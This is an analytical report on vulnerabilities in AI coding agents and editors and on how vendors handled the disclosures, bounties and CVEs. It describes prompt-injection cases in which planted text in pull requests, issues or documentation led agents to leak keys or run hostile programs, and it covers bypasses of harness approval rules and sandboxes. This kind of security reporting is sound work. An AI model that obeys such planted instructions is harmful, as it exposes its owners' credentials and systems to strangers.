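In December 2025 the security company Mindgard found that Cursor's editor on Windows could run a hostile program as soon as a user opened a project, without any model or agent taking part. The editor looked for Git, the tool that tracks changes to code, and its search included the project folder. If the folder contained a program with Git's file name, Cursor ran it, and kept running it while the project stayed open.

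Mindgard's *Cursor 0day* (2026) gives the timeline. Mindgard reported the flaw on 15 December. A month later, Cursor's head of security explained that an automated invitation to the company's private bounty programme had failed. Mindgard resubmitted the report, and the programme closed it the next day as informative and out of scope. The programme reopened it after Mindgard objected and HackerOne, which hosts the programme, reproduced the problem. Mindgard asked for updates in February, March and April, got no answer, and published the details on 14 July 2026.

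Cursor replied on its forum the following day that the report was out of scope for a bounty. Under its *shared responsibility model*, customers decide what enters their workspace, and Cursor provides controls to help them. Cursor added that the flaw affected only Windows, and only folders containing a file with one exact name. It admitted that it had not answered Mindgard promptly. It recommended Workspace Trust for customers who expect to handle hostile repositories.

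The argument for this position is reasonable. A developer who downloads a project usually builds it or runs its tests, which lets the project's author run code on the machine whatever editor the developer uses. Cursor cannot check all that code, and the customer is more likely to know where it came from.

Mindgard's *Does This Sound Like an Acceptable Zero Day Response?* (2026) accepts shared responsibility in principle, but argues that software must show customers the decisions they are supposed to make. Developers open a project to inspect it and do not expect opening it to run anything. Cursor gave most of them no decision to make, because workspace trust is off by default, according to Cursor's *Agent Security*. The same document says that restricted mode "breaks AI features" and that users should open untrusted repositories in a basic text editor, which means not using Cursor for them.

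It is also unclear whether the setting would have stopped the attack. The Hacker News (2026) pointed out that Cursor might have searched for Git before the trust check, and that Mindgard did not test this. Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, told the site that VS Code does not behave this way and that Cursor introduced the problem after copying VS Code. Vendors of similar tools have taken responsibility for fixing the same weakness. Git Credential Manager Core, a program that stores passwords for Git, had an almost identical flaw in 2020 that received a CVE and a patch.

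Cursor's statement only placed Mindgard's report outside the bounty programme, but The Stack's *Cursor says seven-month unresolved bug is not its responsibility* reported the statement as a denial of responsibility. Cursor had sent Mindgard to that programme, however, so a researcher with an out-of-scope report had nowhere else to take it.

In August, Cursor updated its forum post to announce a fix. The editor now works out Git's location itself and rejects any copy of Git inside the open folder. The fix came within seven weeks of publication, after seven months of private reporting, which suggests the delay had little to do with technical difficulty.

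The flaw had received a CVE on 17 July, with a severity of 8.8 out of 10, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-63093* (2026), an entry in the Spanish cybersecurity institute's database. The official record, MITRE's *CVE-2026-63093* (2026), cites Mindgard and another security company, VulnCheck, but no advisory from Cursor. The severity score already accounts for the victim having to open the repository. Without that step, the same flaw would score 9.8 under CVSS version 3.1.

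Other vendors were also slow to fix flaws of this kind. In June the security company Cymulate described them in GitHub's Copilot CLI, Google's Gemini CLI, OpenAI's Codex desktop app and Cursor's command-line agent. GitHub paid a bounty and then lowered the severity rating, and Google agreed that the report was valid. OpenAI closed its report, reasoning that an attacker who can replace Git already controls the system, although in Cymulate's scenario the attacker only had to publish a repository. Cursor closed its report as informative. The Hacker News reported that none of the four had released a fix by 4 June.

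### What runs before the prompt

The Manifold case is a clearer test of the shared responsibility argument, because Cursor's command-line agent does ask users whether they trust a folder. The flaw was in its worktree feature, which gives the agent a separate copy of the project so that it doesn't touch the developer's own files. When a user started the agent in a worktree, it ran a setup command supplied by the repository before showing the trust prompt. The command also ran outside the sandbox, even if the user had turned the sandbox on.

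Cursor had fixed a similar flaw less than a year earlier. A repository could include a configuration file for a tool server, and Cursor's command-line agent started that server without warning as soon as the user opened the project. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-64109* (2025) gives the flaw a score of 8.8, and the CVE record reproduced by GCVE (2025) links to Cursor's own advisory.

| | CVE-2025-64109 | Mindgard's finding | Manifold's finding |
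|---|---|---|---|
| Product | Command-line agent | Editor on Windows | Command-line agent, worktree feature |
| What the repository supplied | Tool server configuration | A program posing as Git | A setup command |
| Did the user agree first? | No | No | No |
| Fix | September 2025 | August 2026, about eight months after the report | July 2026, three days after the report |
| How Cursor handled it | Published an advisory | Out of scope for a bounty | Closed as informative |

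According to Infosecurity Magazine, one of the two reasons Cursor gave Manifold for closing its report was that the user has to clone or open an attacker's repository. Manifold replied that cloning repositories is what the product is for, and that CVE-2025-64109 had the same precondition. The command was in a different file in each flaw, but it could do the same things.

Cursor's other reason was that Manifold had not demonstrated a bypass of workspace trust. That may be literally true, because the command ran before the agent reached the trust check. But the user was no better protected than if someone had bypassed the check, and Cursor's fix was to run the command only after the prompt.

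The worktree flaw affected only people who started the agent with a particular option. Cursor could have argued that it therefore exposed fewer people, which might justify a lower severity but hardly a finding of no security impact. Manifold also said the fix left the sandbox problem in place, at least in the versions available in August. Cursor issued no advisory telling users of older versions to update.

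Anthropic has accepted reports of vulnerabilities triggered by opening an untrusted repository. According to Nizry's *Arbitrary code execution and Claude Code CLI*, the security company Sonar found that Claude Code ran Git commands and loaded some project settings before its trust dialog appeared. A hostile project could use either to run code. Anthropic's first change stopped one of the Git commands but left others running. By 16 December 2025 it had fixed both problems.

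Anthropic also patched a flaw that let a repository's settings suppress the workspace trust dialog. The flaw received its own CVE, whose text is in Corgea's *Claude Code has a Workspace Trust Dialog Bypass via Repo-Controlled Settings File*. In all these cases the victim had to open an attacker's repository, the precondition that Cursor cited when it closed Manifold's report.

### What a "yes" covers

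Under Anthropic's rule, a project must not run code before the user accepts the trust dialog, but accepting it means consenting to the project's whole configuration. Utevsky showed in *TrustFall*, a May 2026 report for the security company Adversa AI, that a repository could approve its own tool servers, which Claude Code started as soon as the user accepted the folder. Anthropic declined the report as outside its threat model.

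Utevsky questions whether users know what they are agreeing to, but doesn't dispute where Anthropic draws the line. Older versions of Claude Code warned that a project's tool servers could run code, and let the user trust the folder without enabling them. Version 2.1 replaced this with a general question about whether the user created or trusts the project. The new dialog mentions executing files "here", but a tool server can read anything the user can, including other projects and stored keys.

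Gemini CLI's dialog listed the servers by name, Cursor's command-line agent warned about them without listing them, and GitHub's Copilot CLI did not mention them. All four agents preselected the option to trust. Utevsky did not study how users read these dialogs, so the claim that users misunderstand them is a plausible inference. Anthropic now documents a separate approval prompt for a project's tool servers, but some sessions skip it.

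The vendors' documentation and the researchers' tests give this picture of the boundary:

| Product | Asks by default? | Held back until the user agrees | After the user agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| VS Code (Microsoft) | Yes, new folders open restricted | Agents, terminal, tasks, debugging, some settings and extensions | Project code can run, and its tool servers need no separate trust decision |
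| Claude Code (Anthropic) | Yes, in interactive sessions | Project settings and tool servers | Consent covers the whole project configuration |
| Codex (OpenAI) | Yes | Project configuration, hooks and rules | Tool servers start at once, but hooks need a separate review |
| Gemini CLI (Google) | No, according to its documentation | Project settings, tool servers and custom commands | Full functionality |
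| Cursor's editor | No | AI features | Normal operation |

OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* describes the limits Codex places on untrusted projects, and Datadog's tests add detail about hooks. When PromptArmor, a security company, reported that a trusted project's tool servers could run arbitrary code, OpenAI replied that the user was "already accepting the risk".

In an untrusted folder, the agent in Microsoft's VS Code does not run. Google's Gemini CLI still runs, but it ignores the project's settings and asks the user before every tool call, according to Google's *Trusted Folders*. This leaves more of the product usable but relies on people reading the prompts. Google's Antigravity editor originally required users to mark a workspace as trusted before they could use the product, according to Mindgard's *Forced Descent* (2025), so it is hard to treat their agreement as a considered judgement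 about the code.

A user's approval can also remain in force after the approved files change. In February 2026 Mindgard reported to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that their agents remember a trusted folder and do not ask again when its configuration changes. A user might approve a harmless project in January and run a hostile command in July because an attacker had stolen a colleague's password and altered one file. According to Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever* (2026), all three companies closed the reports. Anthropic replied that trusting a workspace includes trusting its future contents, which users should check through ordinary code review. OpenAI worried that users would tire of repeated prompts and approve everything, and Google called the behaviour intended.

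OpenAI's worry is legitimate because people readily approve prompts. Mindgard answers that these files rarely change, so an agent that asked for approval only after a change would seldom interrupt anyone. Cursor adopted a similar approach in 2025, after the security company Check Point found that an approved tool server could later run a different command. Mindgard also cites VS Code as a precedent, but that example may be out of date, since under Microsoft's current rules a project's tool servers inherit the trust given to the folder. Codex has since adopted part of the idea. It now records the exact definition of each hook and skips new or altered hooks until the user has reviewed them, though this doesn't cover changes to the scripts that hooks call.

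The consent argument is even weaker when nobody is present. Utevsky found that Claude Code skips the trust dialog when it runs unattended in an automated build, so a stranger's proposed change could start a tool server without anyone agreeing to it. If its trust feature is on, Gemini CLI instead stops with an error until the operator explicitly overrides the check, which is at least a choice by the operator.

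### When the user asks the agent to check the code

Tom's precaution of asking his agent to check the applicant's project for security problems may not help. In a July 2026 demonstration, published in full by the AI Now Institute (2026), Milanov and Khlaaf added a hostile program and some planted text to a real open-source library, then asked Claude Code or Codex to perform security testing on it. The agents treated the hostile program as part of the review and ran it.

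The attack planted its text in ordinary documentation, which an agent has to read to do the job, and did not use any of the configuration files that trust prompts control. Both agents were in modes where a classifier approves most commands, and the classifier didn't stop the program. The attack was designed for Claude Sonnet 4.6 but also worked unchanged on Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In some runs, Sonnet 5 noticed that the added files were not part of the original library but ran the program anyway. In others, Opus 4.8 noticed that the program did not match its supposed source code and still ran it.

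Milanov and Khlaaf say they successfully repeated the attack many times, but they give no success rate. Their work therefore shows that the attack is possible, not how often users would fall victim to it. They did not try to break out of a sandbox, and their doubts about sandboxes rest on flaws that other researchers found.

Milanov and Khlaaf conclude that better models cannot remove the problem, because a model cannot reliably separate untrusted data from instructions. They regard agents as unfit for national security and safety-critical work, and they advise against letting any agent read untrusted data if it can run arbitrary code or reach sensitive systems. Followed literally, this advice would rule out most everyday uses of coding agents. The experiment gives stronger support to Datadog's narrower recommendation to open unfamiliar projects on a disposable machine that holds no passwords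 or keys.

The demonstration also weakens the argument that the user vouched for the code. Milanov and Khlaaf note that Anthropic and OpenAI both promote their agents for finding flaws in open-source software, which means using them on code that nobody has checked yet. Yet Anthropic's security guidance advises users to avoid piping untrusted content directly to Claude and to run scripts in virtual machines. Microsoft's advice is more consistent: users should review a project themselves before using an agent on it. But that rules out using the agent for the review.

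Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's disclosure policy covered the attack, according to the institute, which told both companies about it anyway.

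## Why are some prompt-injection reports paid and fixed?

In most of the refusals so far, the vendor could point to something the user had done, such as asking for a repository, trusting a folder or installing a skill. That argument is much weaker when an agent runs unattended and reads text that strangers send it. Anthropic, Google and GitHub have all paid researchers who attacked such agents, and have fixed at least part of what they found.

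### Agents that read whatever arrives

Many unattended agents run in GitHub Actions, a service that starts a job when something happens in a repository, such as someone opening an *issue* (a bug report or request) or a *pull request* (a proposed change to the code). On a public repository, any GitHub user can normally open either. The owner can have an agent label each new issue, as the small firm did with its overnight bug reports, or check each pull request for security flaws.

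The agent needs credentials for this work, usually a key for paid access to the model and a token that lets it post comments or change code. The job may also have access to other secrets the owner has stored. A stranger who can steer the agent may be able to steal all of these without access to the owner's computer. With a token that can change code, the stranger could then alter software that many other people install.

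The attacker also doesn't need the victim to do anything. Tom had to download an applicant's project before anything could go wrong, but a stranger can start the firm's agent just by filing a report. Such a flaw gets a higher CVSS score than one that needs the victim to act.

Anthropic tells users of Claude Code that they are "responsible for reviewing proposed code and commands for safety before approval". That usual division of duties doesn't fit an unattended job, where nobody reviews anything and the harness's built-in rules decide which commands run. The repository's owner still controls the setup. By default, GitHub withholds secrets from pull requests that come from outsiders' copies of a repository, but some owners override this.

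The problem is fairly common. In December 2025, the security company Aikido said its tests had found the risk at five or more Fortune 500 companies, according to The Decoder's *AI agents in GitHub and GitLab workflows create new enterprise security risks*. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (2026) describes a tool that traces strangers' text through automated jobs to the points where it could do damage. The tool flagged 519 possible flaws in 13,392 agent jobs from 10,792 repositories, and the researchers confirmed 496 as exploitable under their assumptions about the attacker. The confirmed flaws affect at most one job in 27, though the study's precision figure (95.6%) covers only false alarms, not flaws the tool missed.

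### One kind of attack, three rewards

Security researcher Aonan Guan first targeted Claude Code Security Review, an Anthropic tool that checks pull requests for vulnerabilities. Guan planted instructions in a pull request, and the agent carried them out. *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* (Lyons, 2026) reports that Guan told Anthropic about this in October 2025, and Anthropic asked whether the technique could reach more sensitive data. Guan showed that it could expose the owner's Anthropic key and a GitHub token. In November, Anthropic raised the severity rating from 9.3 to 9.4 and paid $100.

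Anthropic also told Guan that the tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection", as Guan (2026) recounts in *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft*. It blocked one of the commands used in the attack and now warns in the documentation that the tool is only for trusted pull requests. It also recommends there that a maintainer review every outsider's contribution before the tool runs. This is sound advice, but it makes the tool much less useful to a public project, where the contributions that most need a security check come from people the maintainers don't know.

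The $100 payment is hard to reconcile with the 9.4 rating. Under its current policy, Anthropic pays the same amount for reports that lead only to documentation changes, so it may have seen the finding mainly as a gap in its warnings, even though it also changed some code.

Guan and researchers from Johns Hopkins University then tried similar attacks on other agents. Google's Gemini CLI Action, which works on GitHub issues, disclosed its own API key. Google accepted the report and paid $1,337.

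GitHub's Copilot agent was better protected. GitHub stripped secrets from the environment in which the agent's commands ran, scanned its changes for leaked credentials and restricted its network access. Guan got past all three. This attack did require someone to assign the issue to Copilot, but the planted instructions were invisible on the page that person would read.

GitHub first closed the report as informative, saying that the problem was a known issue without significant security risk and that it could not reproduce it. Guan replied with evidence from Copilot's own code, which contained a filter and a list of secrets to withhold, showing that GitHub had intended to prevent this kind of theft. GitHub reopened the report and paid $500 in March 2026.

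In its final reply, GitHub still called the problem a "previously identified architectural limitation", described the money as thanks for a thoughtful submission, and said it was looking for ways to restrict the exposure further. GitHub's plans for Actions, published the same month, include limits on where each secret can be used and a firewall for outgoing traffic, according to Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection*.

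All three companies paid for essentially the same attack, but seemingly for different reasons. Google judges prompt injections by their results, and a stolen key is a clear result. GitHub changed its answer only after Guan showed that a specific protection had failed. Anthropic paid for a failure in a tool that it said was never designed to resist the attack. None of the three published a CVE or an advisory for these findings.

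### The delivery route and the flaw

Elad Meged, a founding engineer at the security company Novee, attacked the vendors' own repositories. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all use their agents to handle issues on the projects where they develop those agents. Meged tested the agents in the configurations the vendors supply, so the vendors could not blame the results on a customer's settings, as Witts (2026) points out in *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex*.

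In a July 2026 interview for Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets*, Meged said that prompt injection was "just the delivery mechanism" in every case. The vulnerabilities were in how the harness decided what to trust and how those decisions combined. For example, a harness might approve a command because it only reads a file, and a later part of the same job might publish every command's output by default. Each decision is reasonable alone, but together they can put a secret on a public page.

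Meged's three rounds with Anthropic show how this works. They concerned Claude Code Action, a general-purpose tool separate from the one Guan tested. A detailed account appears in notes on Meged's August talk at the Black Hat security conference, *Elad Meged (Novee Security)*:

- In the first round, the harness ran 23 checks on each command, and all of them passed a command that could start another program. An outsider could use it to take every secret the job held.
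- In the second, the harness approved a list of read-only commands automatically. A separate rule kept such commands inside the project folder, but it did not cover all of them, so the agent could read files elsewhere.
- In the third, the harness let the agent visit certain websites without asking permission, and an outsider could use one of them to get a secret out.

Anthropic patched the tool after each round. It first replied to the second report that the folder rule was outside its threat model and that it had never intended it as a security barrier. It added that it would be interested in a demonstration of data theft, and Meged supplied one. The third round received a CVE, which OSV's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026), an entry in an open vulnerability database, rates at 6.0.

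Vendors can handle a report much more easily when they see the harness as the source of the flaw. An approval rule is ordinary code that always gives the same answer to the same command. A triager can test it without having to fool the model again, and an engineer can change it and release a new version. Vendors told Piao and colleagues that they excluded AI flaws partly because they could not reproduce or patch them, and neither reason applies to an approval rule.

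The distinction has limits, because in most of these attacks the model still had to obey a stranger's instructions. A model that reliably refused would have protected the owner despite the faulty rules. Some attacks also don't break any rule in the harness. Milanov and Khlaaf used only text that agents had to read for their task, and got them to run a hostile program that a classifier had approved. Meged's approach would be of little help to a researcher in that case, unless the classifier itself counts as a promise.

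Guan also blames the design, but for the simpler mistake of keeping powerful tools and secrets in the same place where the agent processes injected text. Guan doesn't consider the text itself a bug, because an agent that reviews pull requests has to read them. Better checks at each handoff would address Meged's criticism, but addressing Guan's would require giving the agent fewer tools and secrets.

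### Google's 10.0 and OpenAI's shared folder

Google responded to Meged by publishing advisory GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g on 24 April 2026, with the maximum CVSS score of 10.0. The advisory also credits Dan Lisichkin of Pillar Security. It covers two faults in Gemini CLI, according to OSV's copy, *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026).

The first was that Gemini CLI automatically trusted the project folder when it ran unattended. If it was reviewing a stranger's pull request, it could load the stranger's configuration, which could run code. An attacker did not have to fool the model. Novee said the commands ran before the agent's sandbox started (The Hacker News, 2026).

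The second fault did involve prompt injection. Gemini CLI has a mode that approves every tool call, which suits unattended jobs. Owners could still give the agent a short list of allowed commands, and Google recommended a strict list to anyone who used the agent on issues filed by strangers. But in this mode the harness ignored the details of the list, so permitting one harmless command in effect permitted any command, and the protection Google recommended did not work.

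The 10.0 therefore reflects two broken controls, not prompt injection as such. An outsider with no account privileges could exploit them without the victim's help.

Google's fix changed how the tool behaves for everyone who runs it unattended, even though some existing jobs would stop working properly. The tool now enforces the list of commands and ignores a project's settings until the owner explicitly trusts the folder. The risk remains, because Google's advisory tells owners to turn on that trust in both cases it describes. Owners who process strangers' text should first follow Google's advice on hardening the job. The main gain is that owners now decide whether to trust a folder, whereas the harness previously trusted folders without telling them.

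In OpenAI's case, a job in the repository for its Codex agent ran in two stages. The first stage read a stranger's issue and had almost no privileges. The second held a token that could act on the repository. OpenAI checked the answer the first stage passed to the second, but both stages worked in the same folder, so an attacker could get the first stage to leave instructions in a file that the second treated as its own guidance.

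OpenAI split the job in two so that the stages no longer shared a folder, and made the sandbox read-only. It also documented the instruction file as a possible source of untrusted text, according to Underhill (2026), in *Black Hat 2026*. That fix protects OpenAI's own repository, but owners of other repositories with similar two-stage jobs may have to make the same change themselves. The published accounts do not mention a reward from OpenAI.

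### Does paying for each bypass hide the problem?

Anthropic paid Meged in every round, which Meged sees as part of the problem. Because a bounty rewards one specific bug, a company can pay generously several times and still treat each report as an isolated, closed case. Meged calls this a "perverse signal" because the underlying exposure remains. From each patch, the researchers also learned where Anthropic had moved the security boundary, and so where to look next. By the last round, they could recover secrets by a route that had survived every earlier fix.

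*Poisoning Claude Code* (RyotaK, 2026) offers some independent support. RyotaK, a researcher at the Japanese security company GMO Flatt Security, reports sending Anthropic around 50 separate ways to get past Claude Code's permission system and run commands. One or two such flaws could be mistakes by individual engineers, but around 50 from one person suggest that the system's approach to judging commands is fragile.

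Aikido reported in December 2025 that Google had fixed its own Gemini CLI repository within four days. In April 2026, Google still had to change how Gemini CLI itself handled trust. The two fixes may not have addressed the same fault, but the quick repair to one repository did little for owners of other repositories.

There is still a good case for paying, and Meged accepts it. He said that Anthropic had treated Novee well, and that its fixes were not lazy and each closed the reported hole. If Anthropic had rejected the first report because it was a prompt injection, the researchers would have had less reason to look for the other two holes, and someone else might have found them.

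In January 2026, RyotaK told Anthropic that its example job for labelling issues contained a setting that let any GitHub user start the agent. Anthropic's own documentation called the setting risky, but many repository owners had copied the example. On 17 February, attackers exploited a similar mistake in a job run by Cline, another agent vendor.

Companies can also pay for individual bugs and still repair the design. Meged's report reached Google through its reward programme, and Google changed the trust model. The risk is that a vendor patches the bug and leaves the design unchanged. A programme could reduce that risk by reviewing the design after several researchers have bypassed the same control, or by paying extra for a report that identifies a cause shared by several bypasses. Meged's proposed repair addresses such a cause by having the harness check whether a command or file is safe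 when it is used, instead of relying on a label from an earlier stage.

### A promise the harness failed to keep

These cases suggest that a report is more likely to succeed if it names a limit that the vendor promised the harness would enforce and shows that the harness failed to do so. If a report says only that the model followed a stranger's instructions, the vendor can reply that all models sometimes do, but it is much harder to dismiss a report that the harness ran a command the owner had forbidden.

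RyotaK's main finding fits the rule well. Anthropic promised in its documentation for Claude Code Action that only people with permission to change a repository could start the agent. But its check also let through any GitHub App, a type of automated account that anyone can create. RyotaK reported this on 12 January 2026, and Anthropic fixed it four days later. Anthropic rated RyotaK's findings 7.8 and paid $3,800 plus a $1,000 bonus for later bypasses. Guan had received $100 for a higher-scored finding in a tool that came with no such promise. The comparison is rough because RyotaK's reward covered several flaws, but the difference is large.

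| Report | Limit the vendor had set | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Guan, Claude Code Security Review | None against prompt injection, according to Anthropic | $100, one command blocked, new warning |
| Guan, Copilot agent | Filter meant to keep secrets from the agent | Closed, then reopened with $500 |
| RyotaK, Claude Code Action | Only people with write access can start it | $4,800 in all, fixed |
| Meged, Claude Code Action, second round | Read-only commands stay in the project folder | Called outside the threat model, then patched and paid |
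| Meged, Gemini CLI | Only listed commands run | Advisory rated 10.0, redesign |
| Manifold, Cursor's command-line agent | Project code waits for the trust prompt | Fixed, but closed as informative |

Manifold's report on Cursor's command-line agent is the clearest counterexample. Its researchers did what the rule recommends by showing that the trust prompt had failed to block a repository's command, but they got a fix and no recognition.

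A vendor's policy on attacks that require the victim to do something seems to matter as much as whether the attack broke a promise the vendor had made. Cursor objected that the victim had to open the attacker's repository, but that can't be the whole explanation, since Anthropic accepted Sonar's reports despite the same precondition. GitHub paid Guan although someone had to assign the issue to Copilot.

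The rule also fails in the other direction, since Anthropic paid Guan without having promised anything. The size of the reward suggests that a severe result alone may earn a payment, though perhaps only a small one.

A vendor can also decide after the fact which protections it had promised. In Meged's second round, a rule in the harness kept certain commands inside the project folder, which most people would take for a security limit. Anthropic said it was not one, and changed its position only when Meged used the gap to steal secrets. In the Copilot case, Guan had already demonstrated the theft, and evidence of a deliberate filter got the report reopened. Researchers are therefore safest if their report both names the limit they bypassed and demonstrates the theft of a secret (their own, in a test repository).

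The rule rests on a few cases that researchers chose to publish, most of them successful reports. Vendors may have turned down many similar reports that never became public. The rule also describes how vendors behave, which is not always how they should behave. Under it, a company can limit its responsibility by promising little. Anthropic's warning that its review tool is only for trusted pull requests is honest and useful to owners who read it. But if another researcher steals a key through the same tool, Anthropic can now reply that it warned people not to use the tool on untrusted pull requests.

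## Why do so few of these flaws get a CVE or an advisory?

Anthropic, Google and GitHub paid Guan bounties for showing how to steal keys through their agents, and Cursor needed only days to fix the flaw that Manifold found. None of the four published an advisory. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* pointed out that without a CVE, companies' vulnerability scanners won't flag the flaw, and people on an older version may never learn of the danger.

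Automatic updates reduce the harm of a missing notice. When Anthropic fixed a hole in Claude Code's sandbox, users with automatic updates got the fix without doing anything. Everyone else could learn from the CVE entry, reproduced in Shodan's *Vulnerability Details CVE-2026-39861*, that they needed version 2.1.64 or later. A notice matters most to people who deliberately keep an agent at one version, as some owners of automated jobs do.

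### Vendors get the first say

The CVE Program authorises organisations as CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs), which assign CVE identifiers within an agreed scope. Many CNAs are vendors whose scope is their own products. According to *Anthropic's CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery* (Callahan, 2026), OpenAI was a CNA by November 2025, and Anthropic became one on 28 July 2026.

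Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August, the CNA with the most appropriate scope, usually the vendor, gets the first chance to assign a CVE. If a flaw is already public and the vendor refuses or doesn't answer within 72 hours, a supervising body called a *Root* must decide whether it is a vulnerability and, if so, have another CNA assign the number. If the flaw is still private and the vendor denies that it is a vulnerability, the researcher has to open a dispute. Researchers therefore have more leverage after publishing, even though the system asks them to report privately first.

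The August rules added a requirement that CNAs offer a way to request a CVE without accepting terms that would restrict its publication. A vendor that takes requests only through a bounty programme with a strict secrecy clause could therefore lose its right to decide first whether a flaw gets a CVE.

Vendors also keep that right under a six-month pilot for AI companies that find flaws in other people's software. Participants may not assign a CVE to a flaw in a product whose supplier is a CNA, according to the CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot*. If OpenAI's researchers found a flaw in Claude Code, Anthropic would still be the first to decide whether it gets a CVE.

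### What counts as a vulnerability

The programme's definition covers behaviour that lets someone violate an "explicit or implicit security policy". The word "implicit" helps users to whom the vendor promised nothing. Someone who asks for librepods reasonably expects to get librepods and not a stranger's copy, whether or not the documentation mentions it. Several more specific rules also affect agents:

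| Subject | Rule for CNAs | Likely effect on agent flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Type of technology | Must not be the only reason for a decision | A vendor cannot refuse just because the product uses AI |
| Missing fix | Should assign a CVE with or without a fix | A flaw that retraining cannot remove may still qualify |
| Imperfect defences | Should not count a bypass, unless the defence is fundamentally ineffective or has a specific flaw | Planted text that gets past a model's training may not qualify |
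| Default settings | Should count surprising or directly exploitable defaults, but may leave out well-documented and widely known ones | An agent that runs commands without asking may qualify, depending on its documentation |
| Malicious code | Must not count general-purpose code that is malicious by design | A squatter's hostile program cannot get a CVE, but the agent that fetched it might |
| Doubtful cases | Should lean towards assigning | Uncertainty favours the researcher |

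The rule on imperfect defences gives vendors their best support. It resembles OpenClaw's policy that a prompt injection merits a CVE only if the attacker also gets past a separate control. The rule was probably written for things like malware detectors, so applying it to a model's training is an analogy. The analogy works for prompt injection, since a model's resistance to planted text is a defence that sometimes fails. It works badly for invented addresses, because a model that supplies the wrong owner for a project is making a mistake in the job the user gave it, not failing to block an attack.

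OpenAI's own CVE policy is narrower than the programme's rules. OpenAI (2025) excludes hallucinations and jailbreaks, and generally assigns no CVE to flaws on its servers, where its models normally run. It also excludes "informational findings", so closing a report as informative may rule out a CVE.

OpenAI could argue that its exclusion of hallucinations rules out a kind of behaviour rather than a technology. That argument is weak once an agent runs hostile code, as it is for similar exclusions in bounty rules.

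### Prompt injections that did get a CVE

Some vendors do assign CVEs to flaws that attackers exploit through prompt injection. GitLab assigned one to a flaw that let an attacker read a private issue this way, and listed the fixed versions, according to GCVE's *CWE-1427*. Amazon did the same for a toolkit in which a crafted prompt could bypass human approval of code, according to GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration*. CWE-1427 is the code for a recognised class of weakness, the failure to neutralise input to a language model, so the CVE system already has a category for such flaws.

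In these cases and in Claude Code's sandbox escape, the vendor could name a version that fixed the flaw. The sandbox flaw scored 10.0 even though exploiting it reliably depended on a prompt injection.

An outside CNA has had less success assigning CVEs to Claude Code's flaws against the vendor's account of how the tool should work. VulnCheck assigned three in April 2026, before Anthropic became a CNA, but had rejected all three by 29 May. Two were rejected for ordinary technical reasons. One flaw could not be triggered in normal use, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-35021* (2026), and the other required an attacker who already controlled settings on the victim's machine, according to Tenable's *CVE-2026-35020* (2026).

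The third is more debatable. The CVE Program's *CVE-2026-35022* (2026) attributes the rejection to Claude Code's help text, which made the behaviour "intended and described" by telling people to use non-interactive mode only in trusted folders. The current rules support that reasoning, since a CNA should not treat a well-documented option as a vulnerability when an authorised user switched it on. But under those rules, one line of help text can determine whether users get a warning from their scanners. The official record now contains only the reason for the rejection, so a user who looks up the number won't find out what the flaw was.

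### The dispute over MCP's local commands

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) can connect an agent to a tool by starting a program on the same computer. Anthropic's development kits for MCP run whatever command the configuration specifies. In April 2026, OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* argued that this design was a critical vulnerability, because an outsider who can alter the configuration can run any command.

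OX's upper estimate of all vulnerable instances is 200,000. It counted over 7,000 publicly accessible servers, which is a better guide to how many a stranger could reach over the internet. The attacker must also be able to influence the server's configuration. OX showed that this happens in practice by running commands on six live production platforms.

According to OX Security, Anthropic called the behaviour "expected" and refused to change the protocol. It considered the design a secure default and held developers responsible for checking any input that reaches the configuration. The CVEs went to products that use MCP. OX lists ten such products, two of which share a CVE number. When OX published, three of the products had patches and one had added a warning. For the other six, including the coding editor Windsurf, the flaw had only been reported.

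Under the CVE rules, if a product is vulnerable because of how it uses another product's specification, it gets its own CVE, unless there is no secure way to use that specification. Only then does the shared design get a single CVE. OX advises developers to block outside input or limit it to trusted, preconfigured commands, which implies that a secure way exists, so Anthropic has the better case on where the CVEs belong. But OX also argues that one change to Anthropic's kits would have protected every product built on them, and the CVE rules don't settle that.

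Separate CVEs help users only if the records are usable. LiteLLM, a program that routes requests to many language models, was one of the three products with a patch. LiteLLM's advisory (2026) clearly named the first stable version with the fix (1.83.7) and explained that an attacker needed a valid key. The official record, the CVE Program's *CVE-2026-30623* (2026), is much worse. Its vendor, product and version fields all read "n/a", and LiteLLM's name appears only in the description, so a scanner that relies on those fields would find nothing to match. MITRE, which runs the programme, reserved the number on 4 March but did not publish the record until 15 July, according to Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-30623* (2026). OX had made the number public about three months earlier.

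### Plugin4Shell, an ordinary flaw in four agents

Vendors can't blame every gap in disclosure on how language models work. The security company AIR found a conventional software flaw, Plugin4Shell, in Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI. All four let a marketplace *pin* a plugin, or tie it to the exact version that somebody reviewed. None checked that the code they ended up with was that version, so an attacker who controlled a plugin's source could replace it with hostile code after the review.

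Claude Code and Codex update plugins in the background by default, so the hostile code could arrive without the user doing anything. Victims could have followed all the usual advice, including installing only reviewed plugins from a marketplace they trusted. At least for Claude Code, Codex and Copilot, however, whether the attack worked depended on where the plugin's code was stored, and GitHub's rules blocked it.

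AIR reported the flaw to the vendors in June 2026. Anthropic fixed it in Claude Code 2.1.179 and OpenAI in Codex 0.146.0, according to Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched*. As of 18 September, Microsoft had not released a fix for Copilot. Google was retiring Gemini CLI instead of patching it, and advised users to move to Antigravity, which lacks the pinning system the attack exploits.

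The flaw behaves the same way every time, and two vendors have fixed it. Help Net Security reported the version numbers of those two fixes but no CVE for any of the four agents. People who keep using Gemini CLI need a CVE most, because no update is coming. Under the CVE rules, a CNA should assign identifiers even to flaws in products that no longer receive fixes, and must mark those records as unsupported. A company's scanner could then flag the program for removal.

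### A flaw with no fixed version

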